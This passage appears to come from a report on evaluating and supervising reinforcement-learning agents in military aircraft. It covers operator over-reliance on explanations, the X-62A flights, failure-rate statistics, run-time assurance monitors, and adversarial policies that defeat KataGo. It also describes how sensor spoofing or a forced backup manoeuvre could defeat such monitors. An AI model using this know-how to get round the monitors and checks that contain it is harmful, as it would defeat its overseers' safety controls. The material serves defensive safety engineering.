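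These figures are less certain than they look. Each group had only 19 people, whose results varied widely, and the p-values for the reliance rates seem too small for groups of that size. The researchers may have treated several results from the same person as independent. A rough recalculation from the averages and standard deviations supports a fall in RSR between the verdict-only group and the chatbot group, but does not clearly support a rise in RAIR or a difference in RSR between the chatbot and the dashboard. The study is therefore better evidence that explanations can cause over-reliance than that chatbots are worse than dashboards.

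### What people learned about RL agents

DARPA ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers worked on classification for intelligence analysis and reinforcement learning for autonomous systems. Slides by Gunning state that the programme aimed for users not only to like their AI partners but to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them.

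Within this programme, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested saliency maps and reward bars, which show reward decomposition graphically, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University with no training in AI, most of whom had played strategy games. The participants watched an RL agent make 14 decisions in a simple war game. Before each decision, they predicted which of four areas the agent would attack. They then saw what it did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

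People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The explanations account for about 12 percent of the variation in scores between these groups, as calculated from the published test statistics. Reward bars accounted for about 5 percent when the researchers compared everyone who had seen them with everyone who had not. Saliency maps accounted for about 2 percent, which could be due to chance.

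The explanations didn't consistently help people predict the agent's choices, and nobody's predictions improved over the session. When the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, every group did worse than random guessing. In three other situations, people who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw neither did best. Information overload is a likely reason. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, yet the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined. An operator with 72 seconds per recommendation would have far less chance to take in the same screen.

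The reward bars were more useful for finding a fault. The agent predicted large penalties for harming friendly units, although after training it apparently never attacked them unless it had no other target. These predictions were left over from training, when random exploration sometimes made it fire on them. Only eight people noticed the problem, and all of them had seen the reward bars.

The same laboratory then changed the agent and the way people reviewed it. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that plans by predicting future states of a StarCraft II game. Its explanation showed the tree of futures it had considered. In a study with 22 students, the 11 who saw this tree made 48 remarks that used the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning, while the 11 who saw only the immediate options made 20. More remarks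 about reasoning do not necessarily mean better decisions about when to use the agent.

The researchers next adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. Reviewers first wrote what they thought should happen, then watched the game, described what had happened and why, and proposed changes. Everyone in the final experiment had the same explanations, but only some used this procedure. Those who did found more of the agent's real reasoning flaws and raised fewer false alarms, and both differences were statistically significant. Dodge and colleagues did not test the prediction step separately, so the improvement may have come from other steps. Participants worked from replays and did not have to act on their findings during a game.

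### Air traffic controllers

MAHALO, a European research project, tested explanations on professionals in a task close to their own job. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports simulations with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyses the results of 32. The controllers averaged about 20 years' experience. In each run, the software proposed a turn that would keep two aircraft apart, and the controller could accept, adjust or replace it. In Sweden, the controller could also reject it outright.

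The researchers varied the source of the advice and how much of it the software explained. Some advice imitated the controller's own habits and some imitated the group's. The rest came from an RL model that aimed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes. The basic display showed only the new heading. A second display added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and a third also included a written explanation that gave the planned distance between the aircraft. Each controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display in two traffic situations.

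Transparency had no significant overall effect on any measure. In one Italian scenario, more explanation was associated with higher agreement with the group's advice and lower agreement with the RL model's. This is one positive result among many comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

The controllers' own preferences are a plausible reason for this. With the fullest display in that scenario, controllers whose usual separation was close to the RL model's target changed the planned distance by a median of zero, while those whose habits differed more changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. The explanation showed the model's target distance, so controllers who disagreed with it could adjust the plan.

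CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the official summary of the MAHALO project, concludes that good explanations should lower acceptance of poor advice. If so, a fall in acceptance could mean that an explanation is working. MAHALO could not test this properly because it did not deliberately give controllers wrong advice. In the grid of possible systems in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, AI that matches the controller's preferences is "doing the right thing", and AI that does not is "doing a strange thing". This shows how easily agreement can be mistaken for correctness, since a controller's preferred solution is usually safe but not always the better one.

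### Pilots and serving troops

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme also studied whether pilots trust a dogfighting agent when they should. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reports that the contractor SoarTech measured pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and from physiological data. SoarTech also tested a display meant to show pilots how trustworthy the AI was. It wanted pilots to take control when the agent was doing something wrong, which corresponds to RSR, and to leave the agent in control when it was better at the task, which corresponds to RAIR.

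Behaviour in the cockpit is more informative than a questionnaire, because a pilot who says she trusts the agent may still keep taking over from it. Physiological data are harder to interpret, since a fast heartbeat may come from the manoeuvre rather than doubt about the agent. Halldale does not report the number of pilots or any results, and describes the next step as comparing the pilots' trust with the agent's abilities.

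Yurkovich tested 40 serving infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune. Before the main task, 19 of them played a game in which they believed they were teaching a small ground robot how to search buildings. The other 21 played a version that only taught them what the robot could do. The robot then searched a real building while the Marines counted coloured blocks on another screen, with five seconds to look at each set and five to answer. They thought the robot was autonomous, but a hidden person was driving it.

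Believing they had trained the robot made no clear difference to the Marines' trust in it. Trust scores averaged 4.79 among those who had "taught" it and 4.96 among the others. An eye tracker recorded an average of about 37 glances at the robot's screen in both groups. Given a choice between autonomous and remote control, 63 percent of the "teachers" and 43 percent of the others chose autonomous mode, but with so few people this difference could be chance. Yurkovich had planned for 50 participants, enough to detect a fairly large effect, but some could not take part because of a snowstorm and the training schedule.

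The counting task is a practical way to put operators under time pressure, but the experiment did not test any explanations. There is therefore very little evidence from serving personnel. Neither Yurkovich's results nor Halldale's account shows whether an explanation helps operators make better decisions when they have only seconds to decide, though armed forces may have unpublished results that do.

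### When explanations have helped

Explanations do not always cause over-reliance. Mercado and colleagues' displays helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. The National Academies also cite a review of 15 studies in which transparency helped people who had lost track of what an automated system was doing. They caution that the kinds of information displayed differed greatly between studies.

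Explanations can mislead partly because people do not judge them only by their content. The National Academies draw on a model by Lee and See in which trust can come from understanding the system's reasoning, from how the explanation makes a person feel, or from familiar patterns. If an explanation sounds "like a pilot", people can give it some of the trust they would give a pilot, regardless of its content. A language model that uses a squadron's vocabulary could gain trust in this way.

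An explanation seems more likely to help if it includes information that differs between good and bad advice, such as the system's uncertainty or the raw sensor readings. A statement that the drone is cutting the corner "to improve coverage" looks the same whether or not the drone has underestimated the wind. People also need time to use the information, and eight minutes was not always enough for Anderson and colleagues' participants.

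Making operators think before they accept the AI's advice may also help. Nguyen and colleagues propose requiring operators to compare the AI's claim with the evidence before they confirm a response, but they have not tested this. The success of the after-action procedure suggests that such a check could work, although its users were looking for flaws after the event. In combat, the delay caused by checking might do more harm than the mistakes it prevents.

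### A trial a programme could run

Suppose the army wants to know whether a reward breakdown helps operators supervise its patrol drone near closed airspace. The drone proposes either cutting the corner or following the marked boundary, and the operator accepts or changes the route. The commander's rule is to cut the corner unless the chance of a violation exceeds 1 percent. Testers can estimate that chance from thousands of simulated flights for each case, and so determine which route the operator should choose.

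Some of the drone's proposals in the test must be wrong. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used a simple version of this method, asking people before and after an explanation which of two game-playing agents had a malfunction. *ASQ-IT* (2023) used agents that drove normally until a particular event made them change their behaviour, for example by trying to hit other cars. The study had only 13 participants, so it was better suited to showing how people search for a fault than to proving which tool works best. Using an event to trigger the fault is worth copying, because real policies often fail only in unusual conditions.

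For the drone, testers could plant errors by making the wind stronger than anything in training or by giving the policy an out-of-date boundary. The normal software must still produce the explanation, without corrections by the testers. In strong wind, the breakdown might show a boundary risk of 1 point when the true figure is 10. The screen must also show the wind speed or the current boundary, so that operators have the information they need to catch the error.

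The trial could run as follows:

1. Operators who have completed the standard course are divided at random into three groups. One sees only the proposed route, one also sees the reward breakdown, and one sees a fluent paragraph of similar length that contains no information about the case.
2. Each operator judges 100 cases, 20 of them with planted errors. In most cases, the operator chooses a route, sees the drone's proposal and then makes a final choice.
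3. In the remaining cases, the proposal appears at once, as it would in service. This shows whether recording a first choice has itself made operators more independent.
4. Half the cases run at operational speed, with a counting task like Yurkovich's. The other half allow more time.
5. Operators predict the drone's route in some further cases, and fill in the trust and satisfaction questionnaires at the end.

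The group that sees the empty paragraph is included to detect persuasion. If it accepts as many proposals as the group that sees the real breakdown, operators are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

The number of operators needed depends mainly on RSR, because only planted errors that an operator would have avoided alone count towards it. Detecting a fall from 45 to 30 percent, with an 80 percent chance of success, takes about 160 qualifying answers per group if all are independent. If each operator supplies ten, and each operator's answers have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the requirement rises to about 300 answers, or 31 operators, per group. Splitting the answers by speed would require even more operators. A force with few pilots could have each pilot use all three displays on different cases, in varying order, but a pilot who catches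 a serious error with one display may be more suspicious of the next.

An error in every fifth case will also make people more alert than a system that rarely fails would. A separate session could therefore present a long run of correct proposals followed by a single error. Each operator would see only one error, so the session could reveal only large differences between displays, but it would be closer to the situation where over-reliance is most dangerous.

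Before the trial, the commander should set the weight given to a violation and to an unnecessary detour, and the programme should decide how large a fall in RSR it will tolerate. The breakdown passes if it lowers the weighted total of mistakes and keeps any fall in RSR within that limit. The testers should also calculate the weighted total that would result from accepting every proposal, because operators who do no better than that are not catching enough errors to make their supervision worthwhile. Trust and satisfaction scores can help explain the result but should not count towards a pass.

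## Testing and limiting the policy itself

If operators miss too many of a policy's errors even with a good explanation, the army can instead measure how often the policy fails, build in limits it cannot cross, and leave its choices unexplained. The US Air Force and DARPA relied largely on such tests and safeguards when they first let machine-learning agents fly a fighter.

### The Air Combat Evolution flights

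The Air Combat Evolution programme, which ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, skipped a planned stage of flying small-scale aircraft and went straight to the X-62A, saving a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In early December 2022, the companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each loaded a different algorithm into the aircraft. The algorithms flew it over several days from varied starting conditions, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. A safety pilot was on board to take over if anything went wrong. Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulation results.

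The X-62A made 21 test flights for the programme between that month and September 2023. The team kept changing the software between flights, with more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical changes in total, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Some revisions took less than a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

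In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The testers moved from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones, and then to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI at any time but never did during the dogfights. DARPA lists further flights in 2024.

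Officials disclosed the number of flights, the order of the manoeuvres, the closest approach and whether safety pilots used the safety switch during the dogfights. Their statement about the switch does not cover earlier flights, so the pilots may have used it then. Officials refused to give the win-loss record, citing national security, and Hefron said asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. The public accounts also omit the number of engagements. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He was describing a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed combat, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* does not connect his remark to particular flights.

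Besides testing flying skill, the programme's team trained and tested the agents to avoid the ground and other aircraft, and to comply with combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, according to DefenseScoop. The team did this "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning that nobody had mathematical proof that the agents would always comply. James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

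The tests also covered a narrower range of conditions than combat would. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors and had not faced contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The Have Heat flights of April 2026 added a live infrared sensor, but the aircraft that the X-62A intercepted was not trying to shoot it down.

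### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that all 21 flights had tested the same policy in comparable conditions and that none had failed. The formula for failure-free trials used earlier for missile evasion gives the highest failure rate still compatible with such a record at 95 percent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
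|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If the policy fails once during testing, the testers would need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The policy also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often would have a 74 percent chance.

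For some standards, this method cannot show that a system complies. In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give as one failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by failure-free flying alone would take about three billion hours, or more than 300 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

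The formula applies only if every trial tests the same policy, but the Air Combat Evolution flights tested more than one. If one developer's agent flew five of the 21 flights without a failure, its record would be compatible with a failure rate of 45 percent. Retraining also produces a different policy, so earlier results no longer count as trials of the new version, though they may still make testers more confident in it.

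The trials must also be independent. The programme's 21 flights may have included many more test points, but those on the same flight are not independent because they share the same weather, crew and software version. If a strong crosswind would cause a failure, 20 test points on a calm day are no more likely to reveal it than one.

Finally, the trials have to resemble the conditions of use. Suppose the patrol drone completes 300 patrols without a failure, and the enemy jams its signals on three of them. The failure rate is below about 1 percent for that mixture of conditions, but the three jammed patrols alone are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent. If the enemy then starts jamming every patrol, the 300 results are almost worthless. They are even less useful against a new tactic, because they include no trials of it.

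A simulator can run enough trials. If each simulated patrol takes a minute, 100 processors could complete 30,000 in five hours and repeat them after every retraining. But the results put an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator, and Hefron's team found differences between simulation and actual flight.

### Searching for the conditions that cause failure

Random trials spend most of their time on ordinary conditions, where a good policy rarely fails. Robustness testing instead varies the conditions systematically to find where the policy stops working. Raz, Nolan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI* for a simulated high-speed passenger vehicle that was unpowered. It had to make an emergency descent from 30 kilometres to 3 as quickly as possible, starting at 3 kilometres per second.

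The RL agent observed the time, altitude, speed and flight path angle. Once a second, it chose one of 11 angles of attack (the angle at which the vehicle meets the air). After 500,000 training episodes, it could complete the normal descent, and the researchers then tested it in several steps.

They first changed one starting condition at a time by up to 40 percent. With changes of up to 30 percent, the agent coped with different speeds and flight path angles but failed from the higher starting altitudes.

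They then varied all three conditions together by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each condition into as many equally likely bands as there are samples and draws one value from each band. With 50 samples, purely random draws would leave about 18 of the 50 altitude bands empty. Latin hypercube sampling would still test only 50 of the 125,000 possible combinations of bands. The agent completed every mission only when the altitude varied by no more than 5 percent, although it tolerated a 20 percent variation in speed. Completing all 50 missions would still be consistent with a failure rate of roughly 6 percent.

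Next, they overrode the agent's angle-of-attack command for five seconds. The vehicle recovered if this happened in the first 20 seconds and failed if it happened after 25. Random errors of up to 2 degrees in the command did no harm, but with errors of up to 4 degrees the researchers recorded a failure after 1,000 runs. A programme could use such a result to set a requirement for the flight-control system that carries out the commands.

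They also fed the agent false altitude readings. Early in the descent, these made no noticeable difference unless they were at least twice the true altitude. Later in the descent, a false reading that lasted at least ten seconds made the mission fail.

These tests showed where the agent failed but not why, so Raz and colleagues calculated SHAP values from about 39,000 moments in 1,000 flights. Altitude had the most influence on the choice of angle, followed by speed. The researchers say this helps explain the agent's sensitivity to starting altitude. But at one change of angle in the individual flight they examined, speed had almost three times as much influence as altitude.

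The SHAP values narrow the search but do not identify the cause, because an agent can rely heavily on altitude and still use it correctly. Lack of practice is another possible cause, since fewer than 4 percent of training episodes began more than 30 percent above the normal altitude. But starts more than 30 percent above the normal speed were equally rare, and the agent coped with those, so rarity alone does not explain the problem.

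The researchers used a conventional optimisation method to find the fastest normal descent, which took 27.1 seconds, compared with the agent's 35.5. The solver's route dived as steeply as possible for more than half the flight, while the agent's was more cautious. Running the same solver from the altitudes where the agent failed would show whether any sequence of commands could have succeeded. If none could, retraining would not help; otherwise, the engineers could train the agent on more high starts and repeat the test.

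Other groups are trying to make this kind of search a routine practice. *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (2023) describes ARLIN, an open-source toolkit from the US research organisation MITRE that uses explanation methods to look for weaknesses in a trained policy. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), written with co-authors from the US Army's armaments centre, proposes a framework for evaluating safety and robustness.

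### Limits that the policy cannot override

Testing can miss failures, so engineers also try to contain the ones it misses. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. A system called Auto GCAS, which works without identifying the cause of a dive, detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up.

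Hobbs and colleagues use this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, which can supervise a learned policy in the same way. In its simplest form, the Simplex architecture, an unverified high-performance controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching a limit. If it is, a simple backup controller takes over.

The monitor cannot wait until the aircraft reaches the limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no driver can save it. The switching rule therefore has to leave enough room for the backup manoeuvre. Suppose the patrol drone is flying straight at closed airspace at speed $v$, and its backup controller brakes to a hover. With $a$ for the braking rate, $\tau$ for the delay before braking starts and $m$ for a safety margin, the monitor switches when the distance to the boundary falls to

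$$d_{\text{switch}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay, braking of 4 metres per second squared and a 10-metre margin, the drone must start its backup manoeuvre 70 metres from the boundary. At half the speed, 27.5 metres is enough. The policy keeps control until that point, and the rule works regardless of why the policy flew towards the boundary.

This independence is the method's greatest advantage. When engineers retrain the policy, they have to repeat the failure-free trials, but they have to verify the monitor and backup controller again only if the drone itself changes, for example if a heavier battery lengthens its braking distance.

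The protection depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If a tailwind reduces the drone's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 77 metres to stop and will cross the boundary by about 7 metres. A larger margin would prevent this but would also keep the drone away from more of the perimeter it is supposed to watch.

### Run-time assurance on the X-62A

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual form of run-time assurance on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly calculates how much room the aircraft would have if it started its backup manoeuvre now, a level turn through 180 degrees. With $h$ for that room, the aircraft receives a mixture of the pilot's command and the backup command:

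$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}$$

Far from a limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control, but it rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region, where the backup controller takes over completely. The constant $\beta$ sets how late this change comes. With $\beta = 0.5$, the backup controller's share is 8 percent when $h$ is 5 and 61 percent when $h$ is 1.

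The "pilot" in the formula could be an AI agent, but in these flights it was a person told to break the limits. In 14 test points over five flights, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, descend below a floor of 18,700 feet and turn into forbidden airspace. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace each time. It also held the g-force close to the limit of 4, but the measured force exceeded it by fractions of a g.

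The overshoot occurred because the model of the controls was simpler than the real controls. The model also treated the F-16 as a single point and ignored wind. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth. In some tests, it lost speed rapidly. The system did not yet limit the aircraft's angles, which might have prevented this, or avoid other aircraft. Singletary heads a company that develops such safety software, but the researchers describe these faults openly.

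Fourteen successes alone are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate of 19 percent. Guardrails has stronger evidence in a mathematical proof that an aircraft stays within its limits if it behaves like the model. The flights tested whether the model matched the real aircraft closely enough, and the g-force results show that it did not and by how much.

Guardrails lacked collision avoidance, which is possible at least in simulation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. Their system checked each command during flight and provably prevented collisions, without requiring engineers to verify the neural networks or the backup controller beforehand.

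Engineers can also impose limits during training. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) describes an agent that can choose only actions that keep a simulated vehicle safe, because it is hard to express every safety requirement in a reward. If the limits apply only in service, they may lead the agent into situations it did not encounter in training.

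### Errors inside the limits

A monitor can enforce only what engineers can express as a measurable limit. It can keep the patrol drone above 50 metres and out of closed airspace, but the drone may still watch the wrong road, report a civilian lorry as military, or circle the same parked vehicle to collect more reward. In a dogfight, an agent can stay within every limit on altitude, g-force and separation and still let the opponent get behind it. These are faults of judgement or tactics, and the backup controller's tactics are no better.

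The monitor also depends on its sensors. If an enemy falsifies the drone's satellite position, the monitor may calculate a safe distance to a boundary that the drone has already crossed. The backup manoeuvre can also be dangerous in combat, because a level turn is predictable and an opponent who knows the limits might try to force it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore discuss whether people should be able to switch such a system off and how much risk different missions justify. They also warn that run-time assurance adds to confidence in the main controller but is not a substitute for it.

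*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly treats run-time limits as a response to the "residual assurance gap" that design checks, testing and verification leave. The limits restrict what the learned controller may do but do not verify the controller.

### An opponent who looks for the weakness

Failure-free trials, robustness tests and monitors all work best when conditions do not change in response to the policy, but an enemy does respond to it. Research on the game of Go shows how much this can matter. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker that was trained to play against KataGo and beat it in more than 97 percent of games.

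The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit that opponent rather than to play Go well. Its training used less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers could submit any position to KataGo's network and see its response, but they could not see its weights.

Their first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, a new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. This attacker still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs could beat the attacker, and human experts could beat KataGo by copying the attacker's method. The same attack also worked against other leading Go programs.

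KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness. A tester who had watched it win 30,000 games against professionals would have correctly calculated a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 against those opponents. That rate did not apply to the attacker, which chose its positions because KataGo failed in them.

KataGo's developer then tried to repair the weakness by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the result along with two other defences:

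| Defence | Effect on known attacks | Result against a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | The original attacker never won | A new ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | KataGo lost only a few percent of games to earlier attackers | The final attacker won 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | The original attacker still won 2.5% | A retrained attacker won 78% |

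The win rates in the last column come from games where the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move. The defences did make attacks harder. In the second case, another new attacker won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. The first defence also failed against a new kind of trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

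Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so training on enough different attacks might eventually work. They suggest generating attacks faster, training against a varied population of opponents, and updating the program while attackers are still learning. Their results cover networks up to May 2024, and later versions may be stronger.

The comparison with combat is limited because an air force would not let an enemy play millions of practice games against its software, and real aircraft have noisy sensors and fly in conditions that an attacker cannot fully control. But an enemy might capture a drone, buy an exported one or watch how it behaves over many missions. Go is also a favourable case for the defender, because the rules are fixed and each player has few options. When changing the network did not help, the researchers considered self-play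 training a likely cause of the weakness. Helsing also trained Centaur by self-play, but this does not show that Centaur has a similar flaw.

A programme can use the same method before an enemy does. It can give an independent team a frozen copy of the policy and a fixed computing budget to train an attacking agent that is rewarded for beating the policy. If the agent succeeds, the programme has a recorded weakness to study, and it should repeat the attack from the start after any repair. Failure shows only that this method and budget were insufficient.

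### What to test and what to explain

Testing is a better way than explanation to find out how often a policy fails. An explanation might show that the patrol drone takes closed airspace into account, but not whether it strays inside once in 100 patrols or once in 10,000. Tests also cover the whole system, including the sensors and controls that an explanation of the policy leaves out. If the policy must never cross a boundary, a monitor gives firmer protection than testing or explanation.

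*Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) takes the opposing view that high reward alone is "a weak basis for trust". It argues that anyone who wants to fly or certify a controller must be able to explain which measurements the controller uses, what it does with them and which physical effect it exploits. Its examples are flutter, which can damage an aircraft's structure, and a sudden loss of thrust in a high-speed engine. Such failures are too serious to let happen repeatedly just to measure how often they occur.

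Explanations are most useful for conditions in which the policy has not been tested. Suppose the drone has found every vehicle in 300 patrols, all in sunshine. An engineer sees from a saliency map that the drone may be responding to the vehicles' shadows, removes the shadows in the simulator and finds that it misses half the vehicles. The 300 patrols had not revealed this weakness, and the testers now know to fly the drone on a cloudy day. Without the saliency map, they would have had to guess which of many untried conditions to test next.

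A failure rate also cannot explain a single event. If the drone reports a civilian lorry as a military one, an investigator cannot use a known error rate of 1 percent to determine whether the mistake came from a faulty camera, a gap in training or an enemy's deception. The maintainer needs to know the cause to choose the right fix.

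## Training operators, supervising the system and auditing its decisions

The first time autonomy software flew one of the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), it had a task that an ordinary autopilot could manage. It had to hold an altitude and an airspeed and work out which way to turn to stay inside an area on a map. When the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, Major Greg Search, the test pilot supervising it, commanded a heading the team had planned to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a mid-air collision.

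Search (2026) argues in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that operators need guidance on telling a useful surprise from a fault. He describes the software as a trained model without naming the training method, but the problem he describes arises with any learned policy.

### When to stop a surprising action

Pilots learn to treat unexpected behavior as a malfunction. This makes sense for software with written rules, because the aircraft should not make a turn that nobody programmed. *Search* gives the example of a combat patrol that loses one corner of its area. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, while an agent might cut the corner to cover more ground. An operator who stops everything unfamiliar will lose the improvements that the agent was bought to provide.

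Whether to stop depends on how likely a fault is and what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a surprising action is a fault, $C_f$ the harm from letting a fault continue, and $C_u$ the loss from stopping a useful action. Stopping is the better choice when

$$p\,C_f > (1-p)\,C_u \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_u}{C_u + C_f}$$

If a crewed aircraft is nearby and a fault would be 1,000 times as bad as a lost opportunity, the operator should stop the action when the probability of a fault, $p$, exceeds 0.1 percent. For a drone alone over empty ground, a fault may be only twice as bad, and the threshold rises to 33 percent. The pilot's instinct is therefore sound near other aircraft but wastes opportunities elsewhere. Search's intervention was easy to justify because the software was on its first live flight and nobody had a record from which to estimate $p$.

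### The proposed agent manual

Search wants the Air Force to write an "agent manual" for supervising agents on any aircraft, similar to existing manuals for flight testing and aeromedical evacuation. He thinks just telling crews to expect the unexpected is too vague to be useful, and that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, is the wrong place for such detail.

The manual would class risk by how hard a task is for the agent, which may differ from how hard it is for a person. A pilot with 20 years in the F-16 might struggle to switch to stealth bombing missions. An agent trained for close air support in a rectangular area, however, might adapt to a strike mission more easily than to close air support in an area of another shape. Language models' abilities are similarly uneven. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, a War on the Rocks commentary, cites tests in which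 Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task.

Simulators would supply a "heatmap" of how reliable the agent is at each task, and the manual would adjust it for how much attention the operator can spare. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to send a command only once every five minutes, which makes a task that needs frequent commands riskier, even if the agent is no worse at it.

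No published trial has tested the proposal, and the probabilities would be hard to obtain. Search points out that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would still make errors if its latest update contained a bug, and that sensors may deliver worse data in combat than in training. A pilot also cannot solve an inequality during an engagement, so the manual would have to turn the numbers into rules, such as "stop any unannounced turn within two miles of a crewed aircraft".

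Operators also cannot tell from average reliability whether a particular decision is faulty. If a quarter of surprising turns in simulation were faults, an operator watching one would still need information about that turn, such as the boundary the aircraft is using or how it scored the alternatives. A faithful explanation can make the manual's rules more precise.

Search says that if the Air Force will not give agents latitude, it should buy remote-controlled drones instead. That goes too far, because the Air Force can give an agent latitude to choose its route over empty ground but none near other aircraft.

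### How the Air Force is preparing operators

Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of CCA flying manuals, and Air Force headquarters is changing its flying publications to cover these aircraft. Search, who reviewed the drafts, says operators still have no guidance for judging whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken".

Much of the practical preparation takes place in the Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada, which develops ways of using CCA. Defense Daily's *Experimental Operations Unit Flights To Spur CCA Increment 2 Requirements* reported in February 2026 that the unit's flights would shape the requirements for the next group of aircraft. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, had recommended a similar approach more than three years earlier. She wanted operators involved early and protected from overload, according to Losey (2022) in *Air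 Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*.

In July, the unit took Anduril's YFQ-44A to Creech Air Force Base for a multi-day exercise. The aircraft flew alongside crewed ones, and airmen practised refuelling, loading inert missiles and relaunching, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Operational testers also collected data, and their commander said such exercises could inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process", MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports. Neither account mentions any measure of whether operators could tell when the aircraft was wrong.

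The tasks have since become harder. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported plans for CCA to join crewed forces in an exercise called Emerald Flag. By November, Shield AI's software had flown several CCA in formation and carried out beyond-visual-range combat tactics, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). An operator who supervises a formation has to judge surprises that involve more than one aircraft.

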